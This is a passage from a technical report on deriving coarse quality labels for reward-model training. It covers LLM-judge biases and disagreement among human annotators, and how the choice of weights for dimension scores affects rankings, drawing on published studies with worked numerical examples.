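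In a test of the measure on factual consistency in news summaries, a general judge, which writes an analysis and then a score, had a gap of 0.12 to 0.22, depending on the underlying model. FactScore, a method that splits a summary into small claims and checks each against the article, had a gap of 0.05 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Errors in the human scores could also produce a gap, because an annotator's mistake can put a text in the second group, where even a perfect judge would disagree with the recorded score. But such errors would affect both methods, so they cannot explain why the general judge did so much worse than FactScore.

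In further tests, Li and Chaturvedi found significant gaps in most combinations of judge and task. They propose having an LLM delete irrelevant remarks from the judge's written analysis, then asking for a new score based on what is left. This worked better than the alternatives they tried, but it requires written reasoning, which Fang and colleagues forbid in their prompt. For factual correctness, checking claims one by one, as FactScore does, is more direct when there is a source to check them against.

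Dependence between dimensions also alters how much influence each weight in the aggregate score really has, which the section on weights takes up.

### Self-preference and length

If a judge rates its own responses highly, it may be biased, or its responses may simply be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two with human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 responses, and the same nine models judged them on six dimensions. Three trained people also rated every response. The researchers then fitted a regression of the form

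judge's score = judge's severity + b × human score + own-response bonus + family bonus + adjustment for the dimension.

The bonuses measure how much higher a judge scores its own responses, or those of related models, than other responses with the same human score. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, and GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their family. Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down, especially for faithfulness to the source. The pattern was much the same when the researchers replaced the human ratings with scores from judges of other families.

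The self-preference was about 0.02, on scores that mostly averaged between 0.90 and 1.0. That is small, but the average scores of competing models often differ by no more than that. On a scale from 1 to 10, a proportional increase would be about 0.2 points. Most labels would stay the same, but responses scoring just below a threshold would get a higher label.

A judge from a family that wrote none of the responses avoids the problem. If no such judge is available, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the bonus on a human-rated sample and subtracting it. They found larger effects for logical correctness than for most other dimensions, so the bonus should be estimated separately for each dimension. All nine judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the bonus may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

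Length bias looks less serious than it once did. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges gave longer responses higher scores, but the link nearly disappeared once they accounted for the human ratings. The results were similar whether they measured length relative to other responses to the same prompt or across all prompts. In Norman and colleagues' comparisons, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

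Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and compared pairs, so their result may not hold for single ratings on other dimensions. Also, if people overvalue long answers as much as the judge does, a method that treats human ratings as the truth cannot detect this bias. The length check suggested earlier for reward models is therefore still worth running.

### Effects of the scoring prompt

Prompt details unrelated to quality also change scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges rate single responses from 1 to 5 on four benchmarks at temperature 0. They changed the layout of the scale and counted how often the score changed. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed on the largest benchmark (2,780 responses).

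| Judge | Scale listed from 5 down to 1 | Scale in random order | Letters instead of numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 |

Nearly a quarter of the responses received different scores under the two orders. Most of the differences were a single point, and a few would have occurred even with an identical prompt, because hosted models are not perfectly repeatable at temperature 0. Neither order was clearly more accurate. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.57 with the usual order and 0.58 with the reversed one.

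Part of this disagreement is a change in severity, which a quantile cut removes, and the rest is a change in the order of responses. Li, Dou and colleagues do not separate the two, so their figures don't show what percentage of labels would change. A developer can estimate that percentage by scoring a few hundred responses with two layouts, applying the quantile cut to each set of scores separately and counting the labels that differ. Averaging the scores from both layouts should make borderline labels more stable, because it reduces an error that repeated runs of one prompt would not. Sunkavalli's results suggest repeating the label comparison in each language. Paraphrasing the marking instructions barely changed the order of the judges from lenient to severe in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

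Reference answers had the strongest effect. When the prompt included a model answer worth 5 points, 45.5 percent of GPT-4o's scores changed. This time the changes were mostly improvements, and with such a reference both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave some of the most accurate scores in the study. A reference worth 1 to 4 points instead pulled the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models towards its own score. Adding a single mediocre example to a judging prompt is therefore risky.

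### Combining several judges

Averaging several judges should cancel some of their individual biases, but the benefit shrinks as their errors become more correlated. If all judges have equal error variance and the errors of any two have correlation c, the variance of the average error of n judges is c + (1 − c)/n times the variance for one judge. With independent errors, five judges reduce the variance to 20 percent of that for one judge. With a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it only to 60 percent, and no number of judges can reduce it below 50 percent.

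Rao and Callison-Burch found that different judges make many of the same errors. In September and October 2026, they compared LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On HelpSteer2, the three LLM judges and one of these models, Jev, had an agreement of 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human labels, measured by a version of kappa for graded scales. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three providers repeated nearly as many of these errors.

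Taking the median verdict of the judges never clearly improved on the best single judge. Some of the judges' shared errors may come from conventions that the human raters knew but the prompts left out, because the raters worked from each benchmark's own instructions while the judges read shortened criteria. Adding those conventions to the prompts could help more than adding judges, though Rao and Callison-Burch did not test this.

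Feng and colleagues found that panels of judges improved consistency by up to 15 percent. They found a slightly larger gain from having a judge first write its own criteria for the question, which led to 16.1 percent fewer contradictions when the order of the answers was swapped.

Evidence from training is scarce and indirect. In *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a language model learns to write both responses and the criteria for scoring them, and a small fixed judge applies the criteria. With one judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the trained model averaged 69.3 percent on twelve benchmarks. *EVOLM* also reports training the part that writes the criteria with five small judges and describes the resulting models as comparable with the single-judge version, so the four extra judges brought no clear gain. This is a weak test of combining judges for labelling, because the five judges helped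 to select criteria and did not pool their scores into labels.

Their results also depended on how they combined the five judges. When a judge from outside the training group applied the criteria to JudgeBench, its accuracy was 46.2 percent with criteria trained using one way of combining them and 31.1 percent with criteria trained using another. With criteria trained using a single judge, its accuracy was 40.2 percent.

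A developer who averages several judges' scores has to put them on a common scale first, for instance by subtracting each judge's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the judge with the widest spread of scores has the most influence on the average. The judges should also come from different providers, and none should belong to a model family that wrote many of the responses.

Shared errors also weaken the earlier suggestion to estimate p1 and p2 from the share of judges whose scores reach each threshold. If judges agree with one another more than with people, those shares will tend to move towards 0 or 1, and the reward model will learn a standard deviation that understates how much people disagree.

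## Human ratings as a source of labels and as a check

Most of the tests of LLM judges described so far used human ratings as the standard. People can also produce the labels themselves. In Fang and colleagues' recipe, human annotators can rate the dimensions in place of an LLM judge.

### Rating dimensions or assigning the class

To make classes from HelpSteer2, a developer can average the annotators' 0-to-4 ratings on each of its five dimensions, then combine the averages and apply cutoffs, as with an LLM judge. Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 annotators in the United States. Each annotator rated both responses to a prompt in succession, so that a much better response would receive a clearly higher score. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness.

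Chen and colleagues instead had their six experts assign the class directly, after considering whether a role-play response stayed in character, moved the story forward, was well written and kept the user immersed.

A label counted if at least two experts agreed on it. The rule is less strict the more experts rated each response, and Chen and colleagues do not state that number. If experts chose at random among the three classes, two experts would agree a third of the time, and at least two out of three would agree 78 percent of the time. With four or more experts, at least two must always agree, so the rule would reject nothing. Six experts could split evenly, so that all three classes met the rule. The training set had about 31,000 role-play examples. If each was a pair of responses, even two ratings per response would have meant more than 20,000 judgments per expert, so probably only two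 or three experts rated each response.

Ratings are more flexible than classes that an expert assigns directly, because a developer can later move the thresholds that divide the ratings into classes. But if those thresholds are quantiles, a response's class depends on the other responses in the dataset, which isn't true of a class assigned directly.

People may also rate mostly at the ends of a scale, leaving few ratings in the middle to divide into coarse labels. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask good research questions, more than 85 percent of the human ratings on a 1-to-5 scale were either 1 or 5. If a developer averaged such ratings over several annotators, most responses with middling averages would be ones that some annotators rated high and others low, rather than ones they all found mediocre.

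### How closely human raters agree

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which suits ratings because it penalises large differences more than small ones. It can be written as

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same response) / (average squared difference if their ratings were paired at random).

If the first average is 0.6 and the second is 2.0, kappa is 0.7. Squaring makes a pair of ratings of 0 and 4 count 16 times as much as a pair of 0 and 1. The table gives kappa for HelpSteer2 at three stages of the project.

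| Dimension | First ratings collected | After improvements to the process | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Kappa is lower for coherence because the responses differ less in coherence, not because annotators disagreed more about it. Nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4, so even randomly paired ratings would be close together. Judging by the published spread of the ratings, two annotators typically differed by 0.7 to 0.9 points on both coherence and helpfulness. The small differences between responses also make coherence a poor basis for dividing them into three classes.

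Some of the early disagreement arose because annotators were unsure how to apply the rating criteria. For example, they did not know whether coherence covered earlier turns of the conversation, or how to rate helpfulness when the user's request was unclear. Clearer guidelines helped.

Much of the remaining improvement came from discarding ratings. When five people had rated a response, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points (about 10 percent of samples). In all, they excluded about half of the annotations. The final kappa therefore measures agreement only among the ratings they kept, and a newly hired annotator would probably agree less well.

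Filtering alone can greatly increase measured agreement between annotators. HelpSteer2-Preference reports a kappa of 0.489 for its raw comparisons. Keeping the three most similar judgments per pair and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and also excluding pairs with no overall winner raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference used specialist annotators and reached 0.890, but after similar filtering, so the specialists' expertise cannot explain all of that agreement.

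Filtering gives cleaner labels, but it removes the disagreement that a Gaussian reward model is supposed to learn. A developer would also need HelpSteer2's discarded ratings to check whether the learned standard deviation s matches human disagreement.

### Taste, inattention and unsettled preferences

Annotators can agree on how two responses differ and still disagree on which they prefer. In one example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in LLM judges, seven people compared two responses. All seven agreed on which was more cautious and which was more direct, but two preferred the cautious response and five preferred the direct one. Better instructions would not remove this kind of disagreement, and a majority label hides it.

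A single annotator can also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot. They searched PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot responses, for cases in which one person had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 and sorted them by the likely explanation:

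| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| A preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Inattention or confusion about the task | 4 | A response that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

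To sort the cases, Ghafouri and colleagues first coded the quality of each response. They called a response "clearly good" if they could think of no reasonable criticism, "clearly bad" if any attentive reader would notice the failure, and "mixed" if it had clear strengths and clear weaknesses. A response was "subjective" if they could argue convincingly for both a high and a low rating. For example, one reader may find a refusal to discuss a controversial question prudent, while another may find it evasive.

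These codes resemble coarse quality labels, except that they split the middle category in two. A normal label covers both mediocre responses and responses that some people would call good and others bad. Only the mediocre ones belong between the two thresholds.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the coding was itself a human judgment. They also coded whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and used that to decide which cases showed no real preference. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that group, which is unsurprising given this criterion. They selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so 25 out of 44 does not estimate how many human ratings are meaningless.

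It is hard to tell how common inconsistency is in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 20 percent of 683 pairs of ratings by the same person on near-identical items differed by at least 15 points, and that the average difference over all the pairs was 23.7 points. For both to be true, the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average, but the 44 cases averaged 35.

PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts are, included three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The same annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

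Such errors may not cancel out when a developer averages many ratings. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The consistent annotators were not necessarily right, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 is automatically consistent.

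The results on harm may not apply to response quality. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Human labels should be most reliable for plainly bad and plainly good responses, and least reliable near the thresholds. A developer can measure how consistent annotators are by showing them a small share of the responses twice. If they change the class on 20 percent of the repeats, some of the mismatches between human and automatic labels will be due to the annotators' inconsistency.

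### Labels that contradict the comparison

Every preference dataset already contains human or automatic comparisons of responses, so a developer can check labels against them without collecting new judgments. The labels contradict a comparison if the preferred response has the lower class. They do not contradict it if both responses have the same class, because one good response can be better than another.

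The contradictory pairs that Chen and colleagues removed made up less than 0.1 percent of their samples. That would be fewer than 130 of the 130,000 samples in their general dataset. They do not state whether they counted before or after correcting labels by hand, or whether the total includes the role-play data that experts labelled.

The figure is surprisingly low given the results in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which used the reward model FsfairX to score both responses of every pair in five preference datasets. In four of the datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the preferred response scored higher in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. UltraFeedback is also one of the two main sources of Chen and colleagues' data.

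The two figures measure different things. Djuhera and colleagues counted every reversal, even one of a hundredth of a point, while a contradiction between classes also requires the two scores to lie on opposite sides of a threshold. In a simple model, a scorer ranks 75 percent of pairs correctly, its scores are normally distributed, and the thresholds are the 25th and 75th percentiles. About 12 percent of pairs would then have contradictory classes, or about 9 percent if both responses to a prompt shared half of the random variation in scores. Without this shared variation, the scorer would have to rank 98.6 percent of pairs correctly to reduce the rate to 0.1 percent. GPT-4o, which Chen and colleagues used, ranked about 87 percent correctly on RewardBench.

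The low rate has several possible explanations. Chen and colleagues may have counted after most contradictions were gone. Their fixed score intervals may have put most responses in the same class, leaving few chances for a contradiction. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4's scores had decided which response won, and GPT-4o would tend to agree with a closely related model that had rated similar dimensions. A table of how many pairs had each combination of classes, made before any filtering, would show which of these explanations are correct.

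A contradiction also does not show which record is wrong. Djuhera and colleagues treat the reversed pairs as a sign of unreliable preference data. Removing them was one of several filters behind a smaller dataset that trained better models than any of the five originals, which suggests that the reward model was often right. Chen and colleagues regard all contradictions as annotation errors. But the reward model makes mistakes too, and sometimes both records are accurate, because a person can prefer a fluent answer that contains a serious error. Deleting all contradictions automatically would discard the cases in which preference and quality really differ, so it is worth reading a sample first.

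A low rate of contradictions also does not show that the labels are right. A scorer that labeled every response good would never contradict a comparison, because the check tests only the order of the two responses. Testing whether each label gives the right level of quality requires human ratings of single responses.

### Cross-tabulating automatic and human classes

HelpSteer2 makes a direct test possible. A developer can average the human helpfulness ratings of each response, cut the averages into three classes, and make automatic classes for the same responses with a reward model or an LLM judge. Counting how often each human class coincides with each automatic class gives a table with nine cells. The numbers below are invented, for 1,000 responses:

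| Human class | Automatic label: bad | Automatic label: normal | Automatic label: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 150 | 85 | 15 |
| Normal | 85 | 330 | 85 |
| Good | 15 | 85 | 150 |

The automatic and human labels match for 63 percent of the responses. With classes of these sizes, 37.5 percent would match by chance, so the ordinary kappa is 0.41. The weighted kappa is 0.54 because most mismatches are only one class apart. The most useful cells in the table are the corners where one label is good and the other is bad. People rated 15 of the 250 automatically labeled good responses as bad, and training would push the reward model to score those 15 far too high.

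Making each human class the same size as the matching automatic class tests whether the scorer ranks responses correctly. To test whether the thresholds are sensible, the developer would instead define the human classes by fixed ratings, for instance 0 to 1 as bad, 2 to 3 as normal and 4 as good. If people rated only 10 percent of responses 0 or 1 but the automatic threshold labelled 25 percent bad, at least 60 percent of the bad labels would belong to responses that people rated 2 or higher.

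The result needs a human baseline. With three ratings per response, the developer can set one aside, make classes from the other two, and measure how well the third person's classes match them. An automatic scorer that does as well as the third person is about as good as one extra annotator. In HelpSteer2, this baseline will be somewhat too high because Wang and colleagues kept the ratings that agreed best.

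No one appears to have published this test. Rao and Callison-Burch came close when they compared LLM judges with the human labels on HelpSteer2, but they used graded ratings rather than classes cut at quantiles.

A similar check in a neighbouring field shows that the work is manageable. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) examines methods that push a model's output towards a chosen feature, such as emojis. An LLM labelled each output as pushed too little, successfully or too far, and three people checked 600 outputs. The kappa between the LLM's labels and the human labels was 0.83. It could well be lower for quality, which is harder to judge than the number of emojis. With 600 responses, the kappa of 0.41 in the invented example would vary by chance by about 0.06 in either direction.

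HelpSteer2 also limits what the test can establish. Wang and colleagues removed non-English prompts and tried to filter out those containing code, because their annotators lacked the skills to judge them. They also dropped the responses that annotators disagreed on most, which are probably the hardest to label. The Skywork scorer had probably been trained on HelpSteer2 comparisons, so it would do better there than on new data. A developer with a dataset of code or multilingual responses would need to have people rate a few hundred responses from that dataset.

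## Combining dimension scores with weights

To turn a judge's six ratings into one number, Fang and colleagues use the weighted sum from the first section's worked example:

aggregate score = 0.25 × instruction-following + 0.25 × factual correctness + 0.20 × completeness + 0.10 × clarity + 0.10 × conciseness + 0.10 × safety.

The weights add up to 1, so the aggregate score stays on the judge's scale from 1 to 10. The appendix with the formula does not explain the choice of weights. It is easy to defend putting 70 percent of the weight on doing what the user asked, correctly and completely, but safety gets the same weight as conciseness, which is harder to justify.

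### What a weighted sum lets through

If a response contains harmful instructions but is otherwise excellent, the judge might give it 1 for safety and 9 for everything else. Its aggregate score is then 0.90 × 9 + 0.10 × 1 = 8.2. A sound and safe response with ratings of 7, 8, 6, 7, 7 and 10, in the order of the formula, gets only 7.35. In the worked example in the first section, the cuts were at 6.50 and 8.25 on the uncentred scale. Both responses would therefore get the label "normal", and one more point for clarity would raise the harmful one to "good".

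In a weighted sum, a high rating on one dimension can offset a low rating on another, and the weights determine by how much. Dropping from 10 to 1 on safety lowers the score by 0.9 points, the same as dropping one point on each of the other five dimensions. Because the cuts are 1.75 points apart, no dimension with a weight of 0.10 can move a response from good to bad on its own. Factual correctness could, since it can lower the score by up to 2.25 points, but an answer rated 1 for factual correctness and 9 on everything else still scores 7.0 and counts as normal.

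A real judge would probably score the harmful response below 9 on some of the other dimensions because of the halo effect. That would lower its aggregate score, but only because the judge had failed to rate the dimensions separately.

### Nominal and effective weights

A dimension's nominal weight is its multiplier in the formula. Its effective weight is its actual influence on the ranking, which also depends on how much its scores vary and how they correlate with scores on the other dimensions. If every response scored 10 for safety, that dimension would add the same amount to every aggregate score and could not change the ranking, whatever its nominal weight.

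One way to measure the influence is to split up the variance of the aggregate score. Write S for the aggregate score, x_k for the score on dimension k and w_k for its weight. The variance of S is its covariance with itself, and S is a sum of terms w_k × x_k, so

Var(S) = w_1 Cov(x_1, S) + w_2 Cov(x_2, S) + … + w_6 Cov(x_6, S).

Each term divided by the total is that dimension's share of the variance, and the six shares add up to 1. The covariance of dimension k with the aggregate is

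Cov(x_k, S) = σ_k × (w_1 σ_1 ρ_k1 + w_2 σ_2 ρ_k2 + … + w_6 σ_6 ρ_k6),

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the dimension's scores and ρ_kj is its correlation with dimension j (1 when j is k itself). A dimension therefore gets a large share if it has a high weight, a wide spread and positive correlations with other influential dimensions.

The table applies this to invented but plausible spreads, with an assumed correlation of 0.5 between every pair of dimensions except those involving conciseness, which has a correlation of −0.3 with completeness and 0 with the rest. Safety has a standard deviation of 0.3 if 90 percent of responses score 10 and the others score 9. The last column estimates how many coarse labels would change if the developer left out that dimension, assuming normally distributed aggregate scores and cuts at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

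| Dimension | Nominal weight | Standard deviation | Share of variance, in percent | Labels changed by leaving it out, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.25 | 1.5 | 28.9 | 15 |
| Factual correctness | 0.25 | 2.0 | 41.4 | 20 |
| Completeness | 0.20 | 1.5 | 21.3 | 12 |
| Clarity | 0.10 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Conciseness | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1 |

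Clarity, conciseness and safety have the same nominal weight but very different shares of the variance. Safety has little effect because its scores hardly vary. Conciseness has almost no share because it conflicts with completeness, which has twice its weight. Leaving out conciseness would still change about as many labels as leaving out clarity, so both columns are worth checking, because the share of variance alone can mislead when dimensions conflict.

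A small effective weight for safety is not a problem in itself if nearly all the responses really are safe. But the deduction of at most 0.9 points is too small for the few unsafe responses, and averages over the whole dataset do not show this.

Dividing each dimension's scores by their standard deviation before weighting them brings the effective weights closer to the nominal ones. With the spreads in the table, however, losing one point on safety would then lower the combined score by 0.33, while losing two points on factual correctness would lower it by only 0.25. If the difference between a 9 and a 10 for safety is mostly noise in the judge's ratings, the division makes that noise a major influence on the labels.

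### Reward gain imbalance

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem. In its setting, a response either satisfies a criterion or does not, and an LLM judge answers yes or no. The score is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no", so a confident yes gives a large positive score and a confident no gives a large negative one.

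They define the reward gain of a criterion as the judge's average score for responses that satisfy it minus the average for responses that do not. A judge that finds one criterion easy to assess may separate the two groups by 20 points, and by only 2 on a vaguer criterion. Each score then has three parts:

score = baseline + gain × (1 if the response satisfies the criterion, otherwise 0) + residual.

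The baseline is the average for responses that fail the criterion, and the residual is the remainder. With a nominal weight w, satisfying the criterion adds w × gain to the total, so criteria with equal nominal weights have unequal influence when their gains differ.

The difference in total score between two responses also splits into three terms. The base signal is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. If the average gain is positive, this term favours the response that satisfies more criteria. The imbalance term shows whether the criteria that only one response satisfies have gains above or below the average. The third term contains the residuals.

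For example, suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 10, 4 and 4, which average 6. Response A satisfies the two criteria with gains of 4, and response B satisfies the one with a gain of 10. Ignoring residuals, the base signal favours A by 6 / 3 = 2, and the imbalance term is ((4 − 6) + (4 − 6) − (10 − 6)) / 3 = −2.67. The total is −0.67, so B ranks higher although it satisfies fewer criteria. If B had instead satisfied only one of the criteria with a gain of 4, and A had satisfied the other two criteria, the imbalance would have helped A.

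The data fit this account. When the small model Mistral-7B judged responses in PointRubric, a dataset with a true answer for every criterion, the summed scores correctly ordered 99.0 percent of pairs where the imbalance term favoured the better response, but only 86.4 percent of pairs where it did not.

Fan and colleagues made the gains equal by using the true answers to shift and rescale each criterion's scores so that failing responses averaged 0 and satisfying ones averaged 1. This made the ranking worse, although equal gains should have helped. The table shows the percentage of response groups that the summed scores ranked entirely correctly. RubricHub-6 has six responses to each prompt and 16 criteria, and its reference answers come from a model rather than people.

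| Judge and dataset | Original scores | After equalising the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0 | 22.0 |

Dividing scores by their gains also divides the residuals. Suppose the typical residual is 4 on a criterion with a gain of 20, and 2 on one with a gain of 2. After the division, the residuals are 0.2 and 1.0, so the second criterion, which the judge assesses badly, now contributes five times as much noise as the first. The unequal gains had been useful because they gave more influence to the criteria the judge could assess confidently.

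The drop may not be the same size for the six dimensions. Fan and colleagues estimated the gains separately for each group of responses, so each estimate on RubricHub-6 used at most six responses. Some of those gains must have been small by chance, and dividing by them would magnify noise that a larger sample would not show. A developer with thousands of responses rated on the same dimensions can estimate the spreads much more reliably. Even so, the result is a good reason to check whether variation in dimension scores reflects quality before standardising them.

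Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one criterion can contribute. Their method splits all the scores for one prompt into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and clips any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer one. This raised the share of correctly ranked groups in all four settings. The clearest gain was for Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6, where the share rose from 37.0 to 42.1 percent. A Mistral model trained on the clipped rewards scored 52.2 out of 100 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 when trained on the unclipped sum and 43.3 before training.

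The method would have to change for coarse quality labels because it recalculates the limits for every prompt, which removes differences in level between prompts. Ratings from 1 to 10 already have fixed limits, so they need clipping less than unbounded scores do. Clipping from below would raise a lone safety rating of 1 towards the typical low score, which is right if the judge made a mistake but dangerous if the response really is harmful.

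### Equal, expert and fitted weights

The simplest choice is to weight every dimension equally. Each of the six would then have a weight of about 0.17, and the harmful response in the earlier example would score 7.67, against 7.50 for the sound one. Equal weights need no data, but the resulting scores depend heavily on how the developer divides quality into dimensions. For example, splitting clarity into "organisation" and "readability" would double its weight relative to each of the others.

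Experts can instead set the weights by importance. Fan and colleagues compared equal weights with PointRubric's official weights, which are 3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones. They also used the official weights to calculate the correct ranking, which should have given those weights an advantage. But across two judges and five score transformations, the official weights ranked more groups correctly than equal weights in four of the ten settings, fewer in four, and the same number in two. The official weights described importance correctly, but the sum multiplied them by the judge's unequal gains.

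Fan and colleagues also trained a 609-parameter network that sets each criterion's weight based on the judge's scores and the criterion's type. The learned weights beat equal weights in nine of the ten settings, though most of the gains were below 2 percentage points. In the other setting they lost by 0.19 points, or about one group in 520. Replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B raised the result for unweighted original scores by 5.8 points, so in this comparison using a better judge helped more than improving the weights.

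A simpler way to fit weights uses preference pairs. The developer puts the dimension scores into the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + … + w_6 d_6))),

where d_k is A's score on dimension k minus B's, and chooses the weights that best predict the recorded preferences. With only six weights to estimate, a few thousand pairs should be plenty. The fit also takes account of both the spread and the reliability of each dimension, because ratings that do not help predict the winner get a weight near zero.

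Fitting weights to preference pairs also has drawbacks for quality labels. If both responses in nearly every pair are safe, the pairs provide little evidence about safety, and the fit may give it almost no weight. Fitted weights also reflect what wins comparisons, including any preference for confident or polished answers, so labels made from them add less to the preferences that the reward model already learns from. Weights set by experts keep the labels more independent of those preferences. If a developer fits the weights, the pairs should not come from a benchmark that will later test the reward model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCORE* that some earlier work searched for the best weights on the benchmark itself, which leaks test data.

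### Weights that vary by prompt

Safety matters more for a question about medicines than for a request to rename a file, so it makes sense to let the weights depend on the prompt. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model, does this with a gating network. As Dorka describes it, one part of the model predicts a score for each attribute, and the gating network produces the weights. Its developers trained the gating network on preference pairs while keeping the attribute scores fixed. Dorka's own reward model is similar, but its gating network takes only the prompt as input and combines predicted distributions of attribute scores.

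ArmoRM reached 90.8 percent on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 percent for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model built on an LLM of the same size. The gating network cannot account for the whole difference, because ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings. In the *ENCORE* experiments, which kept the attribute scores the same, a gating network beat equal weights by only 0.5 points.

Variable weights can also make aggregate scores incomparable between prompts. For example, suppose responses to two prompts are each rated 6 for factual correctness and 10 for safety, with no other dimensions counted. If the network puts 80 percent of the weight on safety for the first prompt and 80 percent on factual correctness for the second, the responses score 9.2 and 6.8. A cutoff that applies to all prompts could then label the first response good and the second normal, despite their identical ratings. Fixed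 weights are safer when all prompts share the same thresholds.

### Lower weights for scattered ratings

*ENCORE* sets weights from the ratings alone, without preference data. Li and colleagues had Llama3-70B rate responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings. Entropy is 0 when every response gets the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. Ratings on rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences. The correlation between entropy and agreement was −0.84 on one safety dataset and −0.96 on another.

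They therefore make each weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy. On a ten-point scale, H lies between 0 and 2.30, so the largest weight is at most about 3.2 times the smallest. The table shows percent accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench for reward models that start from two different existing reward models.

| How the rules' scores are combined | Starting from a Skywork model | Starting from FsfairX |
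|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen rule | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Weights from entropy | 88.5 | 83.1 |

Entropy weights did best with both models, but random weights beat equal weights by 2.9 points in the second column, so differences of this size should be treated with caution. In the first column, most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, which tests whether the model recognises requests it should refuse.

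The theoretical argument for the method depends on an unjustified assumption. Li and colleagues prove that a rule whose ratings have maximum entropy gets almost no weight when a developer fits weights to preferences, but they assume that such a rule does not rate better responses higher. This does not follow, because a judge could spread its ratings evenly from 1 to 10 and still put every response in the right order.

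The link between entropy and accuracy may thus hold only for safety rules, where most responses pass and scattered ratings suggest an unreliable judge. For factual correctness on a mixture of easy and hard questions, wide variation may be what the developer wants to capture. *ENCORE* would reduce the weight of that dimension, while a dimension on which every response scored 10 would get the highest weight but would not help to rank the responses. A developer should first check that the link holds for their dimensions by measuring how often each one gives the preferred response the higher score.

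### When the weights hardly matter

According to a classical argument, the choice of weights makes little difference. The statistician Howard Wainer argued in 1976 that replacing fitted weights with equal ones usually reduces predictive accuracy only slightly. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes described cases in which equally weighted sums predicted outcomes about as well as sums with fitted weights, and better than expert judgement. Both assumed that the variables were on a common scale and that a higher value of each was better.

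This is because the dimensions are correlated. If responses that are good on one dimension tend to be good on the others, any positive weights produce much the same order. The table compares Fang and colleagues' weights with equal weights, assuming all six dimensions have the same spread and every pair has the same correlation. The last column uses the same cuts and normal distribution as before.

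| Correlation between dimensions | Correlation between the two aggregate scores | Labels that differ, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 8 |
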